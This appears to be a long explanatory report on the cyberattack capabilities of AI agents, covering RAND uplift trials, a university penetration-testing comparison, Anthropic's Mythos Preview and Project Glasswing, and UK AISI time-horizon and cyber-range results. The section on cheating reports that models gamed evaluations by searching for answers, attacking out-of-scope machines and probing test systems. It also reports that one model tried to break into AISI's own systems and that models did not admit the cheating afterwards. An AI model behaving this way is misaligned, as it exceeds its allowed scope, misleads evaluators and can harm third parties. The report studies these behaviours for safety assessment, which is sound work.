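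The re-test had no new human participants, so it did not measure uplift in the way the trial did. RAND's researchers started the agent themselves. A novice might fail to install it, describe the task badly or not notice that it had stopped. The researchers acknowledge that installation may still put some people off, but think it is becoming less of a barrier, partly because chatbots can help.

Even so, the lack of a control group is a weak reason to dismiss the result. RAND already knew that almost nobody succeeded on the harder chains without AI. If even half of a new group of novices started the agent and let it finish, their uplift would be close to 50 percentage points. A trial with 20 people in each group would almost certainly detect an effect that large, despite the statistical problems that make an 18-point gain uncertain.

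The time and cost figures need a little more caution because, in at least one case, a model found and used progress that a different model had already made on the same target. This saved it time and money, so its figures do not represent a fresh attack. The researchers also saw a practical danger in this, because if an organisation only partly cleans up after a break-in, the next attacker's agent may find much of the work already done.

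How much the agent adds also depends on what the novice could have downloaded instead. Script kiddies have long used attack programs that more skilled people wrote and shared. An agent saves them the trouble of finding a published exploit and making it work. If a flaw is known but nobody has published an exploit for it, the agent may give them one they could not otherwise have had. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that novices would be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they could not already. The challenges support that conclusion for weak, undefended systems, but they included no defenders, who might notice an attack or use AI themselves.

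Trials with people can't easily keep up with changes like this. In interviews, researchers told Paskov and colleagues that a developer may update a model or its filters halfway through a trial, so that early and late participants receive different help. They also said that participants get better at using AI, so a result may go out of date even if the model stays the same.

Keeping AI out of the comparison group is also difficult, because it has become part of ordinary tools and working habits. If a fifth of the people assigned to work without AI use it anyway, the measured uplift shrinks by about a fifth. The measured effect could therefore shrink because AI had become more useful and more common.

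### Agents and professionals on a live network

Practice machines contain flaws planted for people to find, whereas a working network is larger and messier, and most of what an attacker looks at leads nowhere. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents on the computer science networks of a large research university, with about 8,000 connected machines. The university had agreed to the test, and its IT staff repaired the flaws it uncovered.

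The researchers, most of them at Stanford, paid ten security professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for ways in. They gave the same task to several existing agents and to their own, ARTEMIS. A supervising model in ARTEMIS divides the work among other models, which can investigate different machines at once. A separate component checks each suspected flaw before ARTEMIS reports it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

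Each valid flaw earned points for its severity and for how difficult it was to find and exploit. The table gives the results for the ARTEMIS versions, the other agents that found anything, and some of the professionals. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and CyAgent is a simpler scaffold built for research.

| Entrant | Model | Valid flaws found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | None | 13 | 111.4 |
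| ARTEMIS | Several companies' models | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | None | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | None | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. Its high rank depends little on the scoring formula, since it came second for the seriousness of its findings and third for their difficulty. But each version ran only once against ten people, and the researchers say their samples were too small for statistical tests. The highest-scoring professional had studied the network from outside before the official start.

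The researchers report that ARTEMIS can run for about $18 an hour, compared with roughly $60 for a professional. The $18 figure is for the GPT-5 version, which beat half of the professionals, one of them by only 0.2 points. A different version came second overall, and it cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional.

The scaffold can make a large difference to GPT-5's score. The model scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. In two other scaffolds it found nothing, because it refused the task in one and stalled during reconnaissance in the other. A tester who had tried only CyAgent would have placed GPT-5 below every professional. The scaffold made little difference on Cybench, a collection of CTFs, where GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent. ARTEMIS seems to have helped mainly with organising a long search across many machines, which short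 puzzles do not require.

The professionals and the agents also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that gave them control of Windows machines through a graphical web page. ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical pages, and it reported only minor problems with the same system before moving on. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its page. ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms than the professionals, most of whom made no invalid reports. Its better version had 82% valid reports, and its GPT-5 version had 55%.

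The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it missed. It found each flaw at least once, but needed the most detailed hint for one. They concluded that the agent had more trouble noticing where to look than carrying out the attack. A person who knew the network could supply that kind of hint, so a skilled attacker working with the agent might do better than either alone. The study compared agents with people but did not test such teams, so it did not measure how much an agent adds to a person's work.

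The experiment also did not test whether the agents could avoid being caught, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have stopped. The university did have ordinary protections, including firewalls and a strict patching policy, and it required intrusion detection systems on its more sensitive machines.

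## Anthropic's tests, from student-level skill to Claude Mythos Preview

Because trials with people are slow, AI developers mostly test what a model can do by itself. In March 2025 Anthropic found that its Claude models had roughly an undergraduate's hacking skills and did not substantially raise the risk to national security. In April 2026 it withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of how well it could find and exploit security flaws.

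### The March 2025 assessment

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes the tests behind the March finding. The tests covered four model releases over a year. Claude went from solving less than a quarter of CTFs written for high-school contests to solving nearly all of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the 40 puzzles in Cybench, a harder set, when it had five attempts at each. Anthropic's best model a year earlier had solved about 5%. The testers also wrote new puzzles to make sure that Claude was not repeating solutions from its training data, and they were confident that the improvement was real.

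Anthropic called these results "early warning" signs of rapid progress. Claude still did poorly at finding flaws in programs when it lacked their source code, and at attacking a network of many machines. The second weakness mattered more for the verdict, because an intruder who breaks into one computer usually has to reach others to get anything valuable.

### A toolkit that made the difference

The evidence about networks came from an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which an Anthropic researcher took part. *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks* (Singer, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. One imitated the network of Equifax, a credit reporting agency from which hackers stole a huge amount of personal data in 2017.

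The researchers drew an attack graph for each network to see where the models went wrong. Each point on the graph is something the attacker has achieved, such as access to a web server, and each line is an action that leads from one point to the next. A successful attack is a path that reaches every goal. The graph for the Equifax network has 246 points.

Three models each made five attempts at each network with ordinary hacking tools. The best result in these 150 attempts was one stolen file out of 25. Some of the models' commands targeted flaws that the machines did not have. Others were sensible but wrong in detail, such as a network scan with the wrong settings.

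The researchers then gave the models Incalmo, a toolkit that sits between the model and the network. The model chooses a broad action, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and Incalmo turns it into exact commands. Incalmo also tracks what the attacker has learned and helps pick out the actions that could advance the attack. With it, models fully compromised five of the ten networks and partly compromised four more. Even small models succeeded with Incalmo where larger ones had failed without it. When the researchers removed the part that carries out the actions, no model reached any goal.

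Incalmo did some of the hacking itself, so the results with it reflect more than the models' own ability. It came with five ready-made exploits, and Anthropic noted that the researchers had built some of its tools with these networks in mind. The networks also had no active defenders. But the experiment showed that the models could already plan an attack across dozens of machines if other software handled the details. The models could not do this alone, as Anthropic found, but a skilled group could have written the software they needed.

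Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that better models might make toolkits like Incalmo unnecessary. In January 2026 it reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed the Equifax attack in two of five attempts using only standard, freely available tools. The model recognised the old flaw at once and wrote a working exploit from memory. But it still made no meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of the nine networks in this round. The security technologist Bruce Schneier highlighted the result on his blog (Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*) and expected automatic exploitation to bring a major change in cybersecurity.

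### Progress during 2025

Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 was better than earlier models at carrying out multi-step attacks and at changing its approach when something failed. The model still tended to lose track of long plans when it met an unexpected obstacle.

Anthropic (2025) also entered Claude in seven hacking and network defence competitions, most of them for students or other human teams. It finished in the top 3% of PicoCTF, a contest aimed at high-school students, but solved nothing at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing. In an invitation-only contest for technology companies, Claude was in fourth place after solving 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, but it solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. Some of its failures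 were unlike any a person would have. For example, it could never use one server because logging in started an animation of an aquarium, and the text-drawn fish filled its context window until it lost track of its task.

At PicoCTF, Claude progressed most slowly while a researcher copied challenges into a chat window, and sped up once it could use hacking tools directly. RAND's work later showed the same gap between chatbots and agents.

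By October 2025 Anthropic thought AI's effect on cybersecurity had reached an "inflection point". Its *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reported that Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of Cybench challenges with ten attempts at each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had solved 35.9% under the same conditions.

Sonnet 4.5 also found unreported flaws in real software much more often when it had more attempts. It found them in 5% of projects with one attempt at each, and in over 33% with 30. If all the projects had been equally difficult, 30 independent attempts at each would have succeeded in about 79% of them (1 − 0.95³⁰). The lower figure suggests that Sonnet 4.5 had a good chance with some projects and almost none with others. This unevenness offers little protection against attackers who don't mind which software they find flaws in.

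### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each, so the test could no longer measure progress. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrated on zero-days, which a model cannot have memorised because nobody has published them.

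The researchers ran Mythos Preview in Claude Code, in an isolated environment with a program and its source code, and asked it in a short paragraph to find a security flaw. They ran many copies at once on different files. They report that it found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

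Crashing a machine is much less serious than controlling it. In FreeBSD, another operating system, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider full control of a server, with no human help after the first request. Anthropic engineers without security training asked the model to find similar flaws overnight and had a working exploit in the morning. This suggests a very large uplift for people with general technical skills, though it was not a controlled trial.

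Mythos Preview found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but it could not turn any of them into a successful remote attack, even after several thousand scans. It did write exploits that gave an ordinary user of a Linux machine full control of it, sometimes by combining up to four flaws.

The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months earlier, shows where the change was greatest. The last two rows come from tests that Cheng, Lucas and colleagues described in May in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026).

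| Test | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known flaws into a working exploit | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes in 250 attempts |
| ExploitGym | Exploit each of 898 known flaws within two hours | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench | Take control of a browser's JavaScript engine through each of 41 known flaws | 0 | 21 |

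On CyberGym, Mythos Preview looks like an ordinary improvement on Opus 4.6, which was already good. On the other three tests, it did what Opus 4.6 could hardly do. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was true of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's next model made it out of date within a month.

The Firefox result is less impressive than it first appears because almost all of the 181 successes used the same two flaws, as Anthropic explained in the model's system card. When testers removed those flaws and reran the test, Mythos Preview still made some progress in 85.2% of attempts but achieved a full exploit in only 4.4%, according to hugobowne's transcription of the system card's charts in *Firefox 147*. The test also left out the sandbox, a barrier that stops an attacker who has taken over a web page from reaching the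 rest of the computer.

The May tests used a wider range of flaws and support the same conclusion more strongly. ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, scores exploits automatically and kept an important browser defence switched on. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators checked the results and the records of each attempt. Only one other model on the scoreboard took full control, and it did so for two of the 41 flaws with a proprietary scaffold. ExploitGym was easier in one respect, because several defences were switched off in the main comparison. Both tests told the model which flaw to exploit, so neither measured how well it could find new ones.

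Attackers can still use known flaws to break into unpatched systems. In a follow-up, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and it built working exploits for eight of the patched flaws. It also built eight exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, each of which gave an ordinary user full control. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits when the testers switched off the models' safeguards.

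### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave two main reasons for withholding Mythos Preview. The company had no safeguards that could reliably stop criminals from using such a model while still letting security specialists do similar work. It also expected other companies to build equally capable models soon, and wanted defenders to fix as much software as possible first. Anthropic was already dealing with misuse, and had banned 832 accounts for breaking its cyber rules in the year before the announcement.

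Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out the plan to give defenders early access to the model. Its partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software could also use the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended the project in June to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

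Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects produced 23,019 possible flaws. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity, and reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. The reviewers found that 90.6% of the flaws they checked were real, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical.

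Repairing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Someone has to confirm each flaw, report it and write a patch that does not break anything else, and volunteers maintain much of this software. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes figures showing that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, so the true backlog is probably smaller.

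### Marketing and evidence

Anthropic sells Claude, so it gained from headlines about a model too powerful to release. Glasswing also introduced the model to large customers, who would pay for it after using up their free credits. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". He rejected the common view that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details.

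Outsiders could check very little at first, because more than 99% of the flaws had no patch and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its unpublished reports and exploits. When it releases one of these documents, anyone can confirm that it matches its fingerprint and so existed in April. Until then, the fingerprint is no evidence of what the document contains.

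One early claim, about a flaw in OpenBSD, was easier to check. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, found the March 2026 repair and saw that the code was about 27 years old. He thought that calling a model too dangerous was a good way to create excitement, but that the caution was justified in this case. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and of the download tool curl, who had seen AI-written security reports go from mostly worthless to often good. Their comments support the claim that AI had become good at finding flaws, but they were not specifically about Mythos Preview.

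The FreeBSD example is weaker evidence of a leap. flyingpenguin's critical post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* points out that Opus 4.6 could reproduce the exploit in four hours. Carlini and colleagues had acknowledged that Opus 4.6 could exploit this flaw with human guidance, and claimed only that Mythos Preview needed none. Reproducing an exploit for a published flaw is also easier than finding the flaw and exploiting it unaided.

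The most detailed outside check of how serious the flaws were is *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), which examined Anthropic's public list of findings for the security company VulnCheck after almost five months. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. In April, Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. This small sample therefore gave too favourable a picture of the model's ratings. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while its detailed list contained 202. The maintainers of curl accepted one of five reported flaws as a real vulnerability.

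Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the reviewed findings were real, because the list contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings (247) than repaired ones (202). That comparison is not very informative because most of the 2,736 listed findings were still awaiting repair. Withdrawn and duplicate findings made up 9% of the list, although that share could grow as maintainers work through the rest.

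These criticisms give good reason to discount heavily the headline numbers of serious flaws. They are much weaker against the claim that Mythos Preview was far better at writing exploits. Schneier's objection doesn't affect that claim, because Anthropic said that its public models were already very good at finding flaws. ExploitBench supports the claim, and so do the tests by AISI, which has no model to sell and found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated network attacks.

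### How much warning "not yet" gave

The 2025 assessment was right about the direction of progress. It identified attacks across networks as an important remaining weakness and predicted that better models would need less help from special tools. But it did not define how capable a model would have to be to raise national-security risk substantially, or estimate how far Claude was from that point, so readers could not tell how soon a model might reach it.

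The test scores were only a partial guide to what models would be able to do. Anyone who extended the trend on Cybench could have guessed that models would solve nearly all of its puzzles during 2026, but it was not clear what a perfect score would mean for attacks on real software. Scores for writing complete exploits stayed close to zero until they jumped.

Such a jump is possible even if the underlying skills improve steadily. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes the exploit in about 0.6% of attempts (0.6¹⁰), while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Real steps are not independent or equally difficult, but the example shows why a model can score near zero on a whole task and still be close to succeeding at it.

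Testing the separate steps of an attack gives earlier warning than testing only whether a model can complete it. ExploitBench measures 16 steps, and Opus 4.6 had already made progress on some of them without completing any exploit. In the Incalmo experiment in early 2025, a toolkit handled the steps that models were bad at, which showed that they could already do much of the planning. That finding was a better warning than the result that they fell short.

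In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. Less than seven months later, AISI published its Zero Energy results for two OpenAI models. OpenAI had therefore reached that level of ability at the early end of the forecast, although safeguards still restricted what ordinary customers could do with its models.

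## The UK AI Security Institute's timed tasks and simulated networks

Anthropic replaced its tests as they became too easy for its models, so its results from 2024 are hard to compare with those from 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a more consistent record. It has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023, and it uses a fixed set of puzzles to compare old models with new ones. It also builds simulated networks, and in December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the hardest of these in every completed run.

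### Grading tasks by skill and by time

AISI's puzzles are CTFs that require skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacking websites and breaking cryptography. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* divides the 70 puzzles in the fixed set into four levels by how much experience a person would typically need to solve them.

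| Level | Typical experience | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical job, such as data analyst, but little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

In late 2023, models succeeded in fewer than 9% of their attempts at apprentice tasks. By 2025, the best models succeeded about 50% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

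Success rates at each level show that models are improving, but they are a poor measure of how fast. A rate cannot rise above 100%, and a step from 10% to 20% may not represent the same progress as a step from 80% to 90%. AISI therefore also grades each task by how long a human expert would take to complete it. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

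From these times AISI calculates a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. It follows a method that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed for software tasks. The testers run a model several times on every task and then fit a curve that describes how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve can be written like this:

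chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here *t* is the time an expert needs for a task, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* controls how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Fitting means finding the values of *h* and *k* that best match the recorded successes and failures.

Suppose *h* is one hour and *k* is 1. The model then has a 50% chance at a one-hour task, a 20% chance at a four-hour task and an 80% chance at a 15-minute task. Its 50% time horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. AISI now mostly reports the 80% figure. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

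The 16-minute figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long Sonnet 4.5 could work, and a model may take much more or less time than a person would. AISI also warns that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and that they easily complete others that people find hard.

### From eight months to 4.7

AISI measures the pace of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the time horizons of the most capable model at each date. The curve gives a doubling time, the number of months the horizon takes to double. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026.

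The difference is larger than it may sound. If a model has a time horizon of one hour today, the best model a year from now would have a horizon of:

2^(12 / 8) ≈ 2.8 hours, if horizons double every eight months

2^(12 / 4.7) ≈ 5.9 hours, if they double every 4.7 months

After one year, the horizon is about twice as long at the faster rate as at the slower one, and after two years it is more than four times as long (34 hours compared with 8). An organisation that expected to have two years before models could complete a full working day's hacking task would have about 14 months at the faster rate.

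Progress probably did not speed up this much between November and February. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts the eight-month estimate with models going back to early 2023 and calls it an upper bound on the doubling time. The 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Some of the change comes from leaving out the slower early years. The later starting date makes more sense for predicting the next year, provided the models since then have enough in common.

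The estimate also depends on few models, but the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI removed any one of them. METR's data on software tasks give a similar figure of 4.2 months, which makes it less likely that AISI's choice of puzzles produced the trend.

Then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 arrived in April 2026, and both did much better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell in May whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a new trend, partly because it was running out of difficult tasks. Its longest puzzle would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and also the sixth once the testers removed a limit on computing. When a model hardly ever fails, testers can barely estimate how long a task must be before its success rate starts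 to fall, so its time horizon could be slightly longer than the longest task or many times longer.

### Larger budgets, better results

The limit was 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, per task. Testers limit tokens to keep tests affordable and comparable. AISI and other testers had assumed that a higher limit would make little difference, because older models tended to get stuck early and waste their remaining tokens.

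This stopped being true of the best models in about November 2025. AISI worked with Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). They found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

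A fixed token cap affects long tasks most, so a model may fail one because the testers stopped it too soon. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent typically needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. For the strongest models in mid-2026, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

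The cap also affects the estimated pace of progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher cap. If the trend behind the 4.7-month estimate steepened by the same amount, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months. A one-hour horizon would then grow to about 17 hours in a year, instead of 6.

Attackers can afford these budgets. AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt with the 50-million-token cap and less than $60 for the most expensive one. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If $1 attempts succeed 1% of the time, $10 attempts 40% and $100 attempts 50%, the costs per success are $100, $25 and $200 respectively. A tester who tried only the $1 attempts would overestimate the cost of a successful attack by a factor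 of four.

Better scaffolds have a similar effect. In 2025, AISI's testers spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave to one leading model. Its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the tokens that an ordinary scaffold used. Small budgets and simple scaffolds both make a model look weaker than it is, so AISI's published time horizons are probably too short.

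### Cheating

A model can also look stronger than it is if it gets the answer in a way the testers meant to rule out. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, examined this in the institute's cyber tests. AISI counted an action as cheating if it broke the rules or went outside the task's scope to reach the goal. For example, some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked a machine that was not the target or probed the testing software for the hidden text.

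All five models tried to cheat in some runs, although nobody had asked them to. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7.8% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1% (67 of 475), with the other three models in between, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI searched the records for cheating with another language model, which may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

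In one case, the testers had accidentally set an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI thought the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. AISI later disclosed a more serious incident, in which agents in a routine cyber test took sustained action against real people and organisations, according to a summary on its blog.

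When asked about their behaviour, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI therefore has people read the records of the runs behind its published capability results. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

Cheating probably distorts AISI's figures less than the token cap does. If all 67 of GPT-5.4's detected cheating attempts had worked, gone unnoticed and turned a failure into a success, its success rate would have been 14 percentage points too high. The reviewers look for these cases, so the error should be much smaller. But reading the records takes time, and a more capable model may find ways to cheat that the reviewers do not recognise.

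### The Last Ones

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four connected sections. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether the model could get in from outside.

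Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps. In April Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range based on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done.

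Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could easily be chance. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the later version of Mythos Preview was stronger. AISI pointed out that both versions had the same name. A company can improve a model substantially without announcing a new one, and a tester who examined the earlier version would not know that the model had changed.

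The Last Ones also shows that a small token budget can hide what a model is able to do. No model completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed under the 2.5-million-token cap used for the puzzles. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its first two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models got further with larger budgets, and the researchers did not see the gains stop.

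By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed the full simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The simulation was becoming too easy to show differences between the strongest models.

It was also weakly defended, so a model that succeeded on it might still fail against a better-protected company. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, tested models on several ranges whose machines ran defensive software. The models sometimes got past this software, but they left warning signals in doing so. They also missed less obvious ways in and struggled with long sequences of actions after a break-in, and their results varied widely between runs. The researchers concluded in June that the models were far from reliable as attackers working alone.

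### How far behind open-weight models are

Nobody can restrict who uses an open-weight model after its release, so AISI measures how long these models take to match the best closed models, whose developers control access. In July 2026 it estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The new figure comes mainly from GLM-5.2, which AISI considered the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it ran the tests. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the puzzles as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the puzzles, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest models even when new. Open-weight models therefore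 seem to be further behind at sustaining a long attack than at solving separate problems. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

Defenders can use the lag in months to estimate how long they have to prepare, but not how much weaker the open-weight models are. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the leading models' horizons are about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. After a sudden jump like the one in April 2026, the same lag means a much larger difference in ability. AISI cautioned that its result does not show whether open-weight models will repeat that jump as quickly. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also jointly tested the open-weight Kimi K3 and found it behind the leading American models.

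Open-weight models offer the older level of ability much more cheaply. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts would help with a step that the model gets right only occasionally, but not with one it can never do.

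### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the range's security. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research sections each have their own system of accounts and permissions. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the machines run protective software, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic.

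The builders of The Last Ones planted weaknesses that formed a route to the goal. Zero Energy has no planted route, so the testers did not know in advance how an attacker could succeed, or whether it was possible. They gave each model a computer connected to the network but no login details. The model had to work out for itself how to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows machines.

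AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two such models had already succeeded.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
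| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault interrupted a twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour figure in many headlines comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model's typical run took about three times as long.

These results are much more consistent than those on The Last Ones. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 74% under the same conditions, with 95% confidence. The models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. According to Help Net Security's report on the institute's technical report, they formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. This matters because an attacker who relies on known weaknesses has few options on a network where none have been planted.

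Several features of the test made it easier or harder than an attack on a real company. AISI disclosed these features, and the likely effects in the table are inferences from them.

| Condition | Likely effect for the model |
|---|---|
| No people or AI systems responded to suspicious activity | Easier |
| A setup error exposed internal systems from the start | Easier |
| Some Windows protections were off, including one that guards stored login details | Easier |
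| The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards | Easier |
| The model needed only to recover one administrator's password data | Easier |
| The network was small and used no cloud services | Unclear |
| There were no real users or neglected old systems | Harder |
| The model had no internet access | Harder |

The testers had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a real attacker would first need a way around them.

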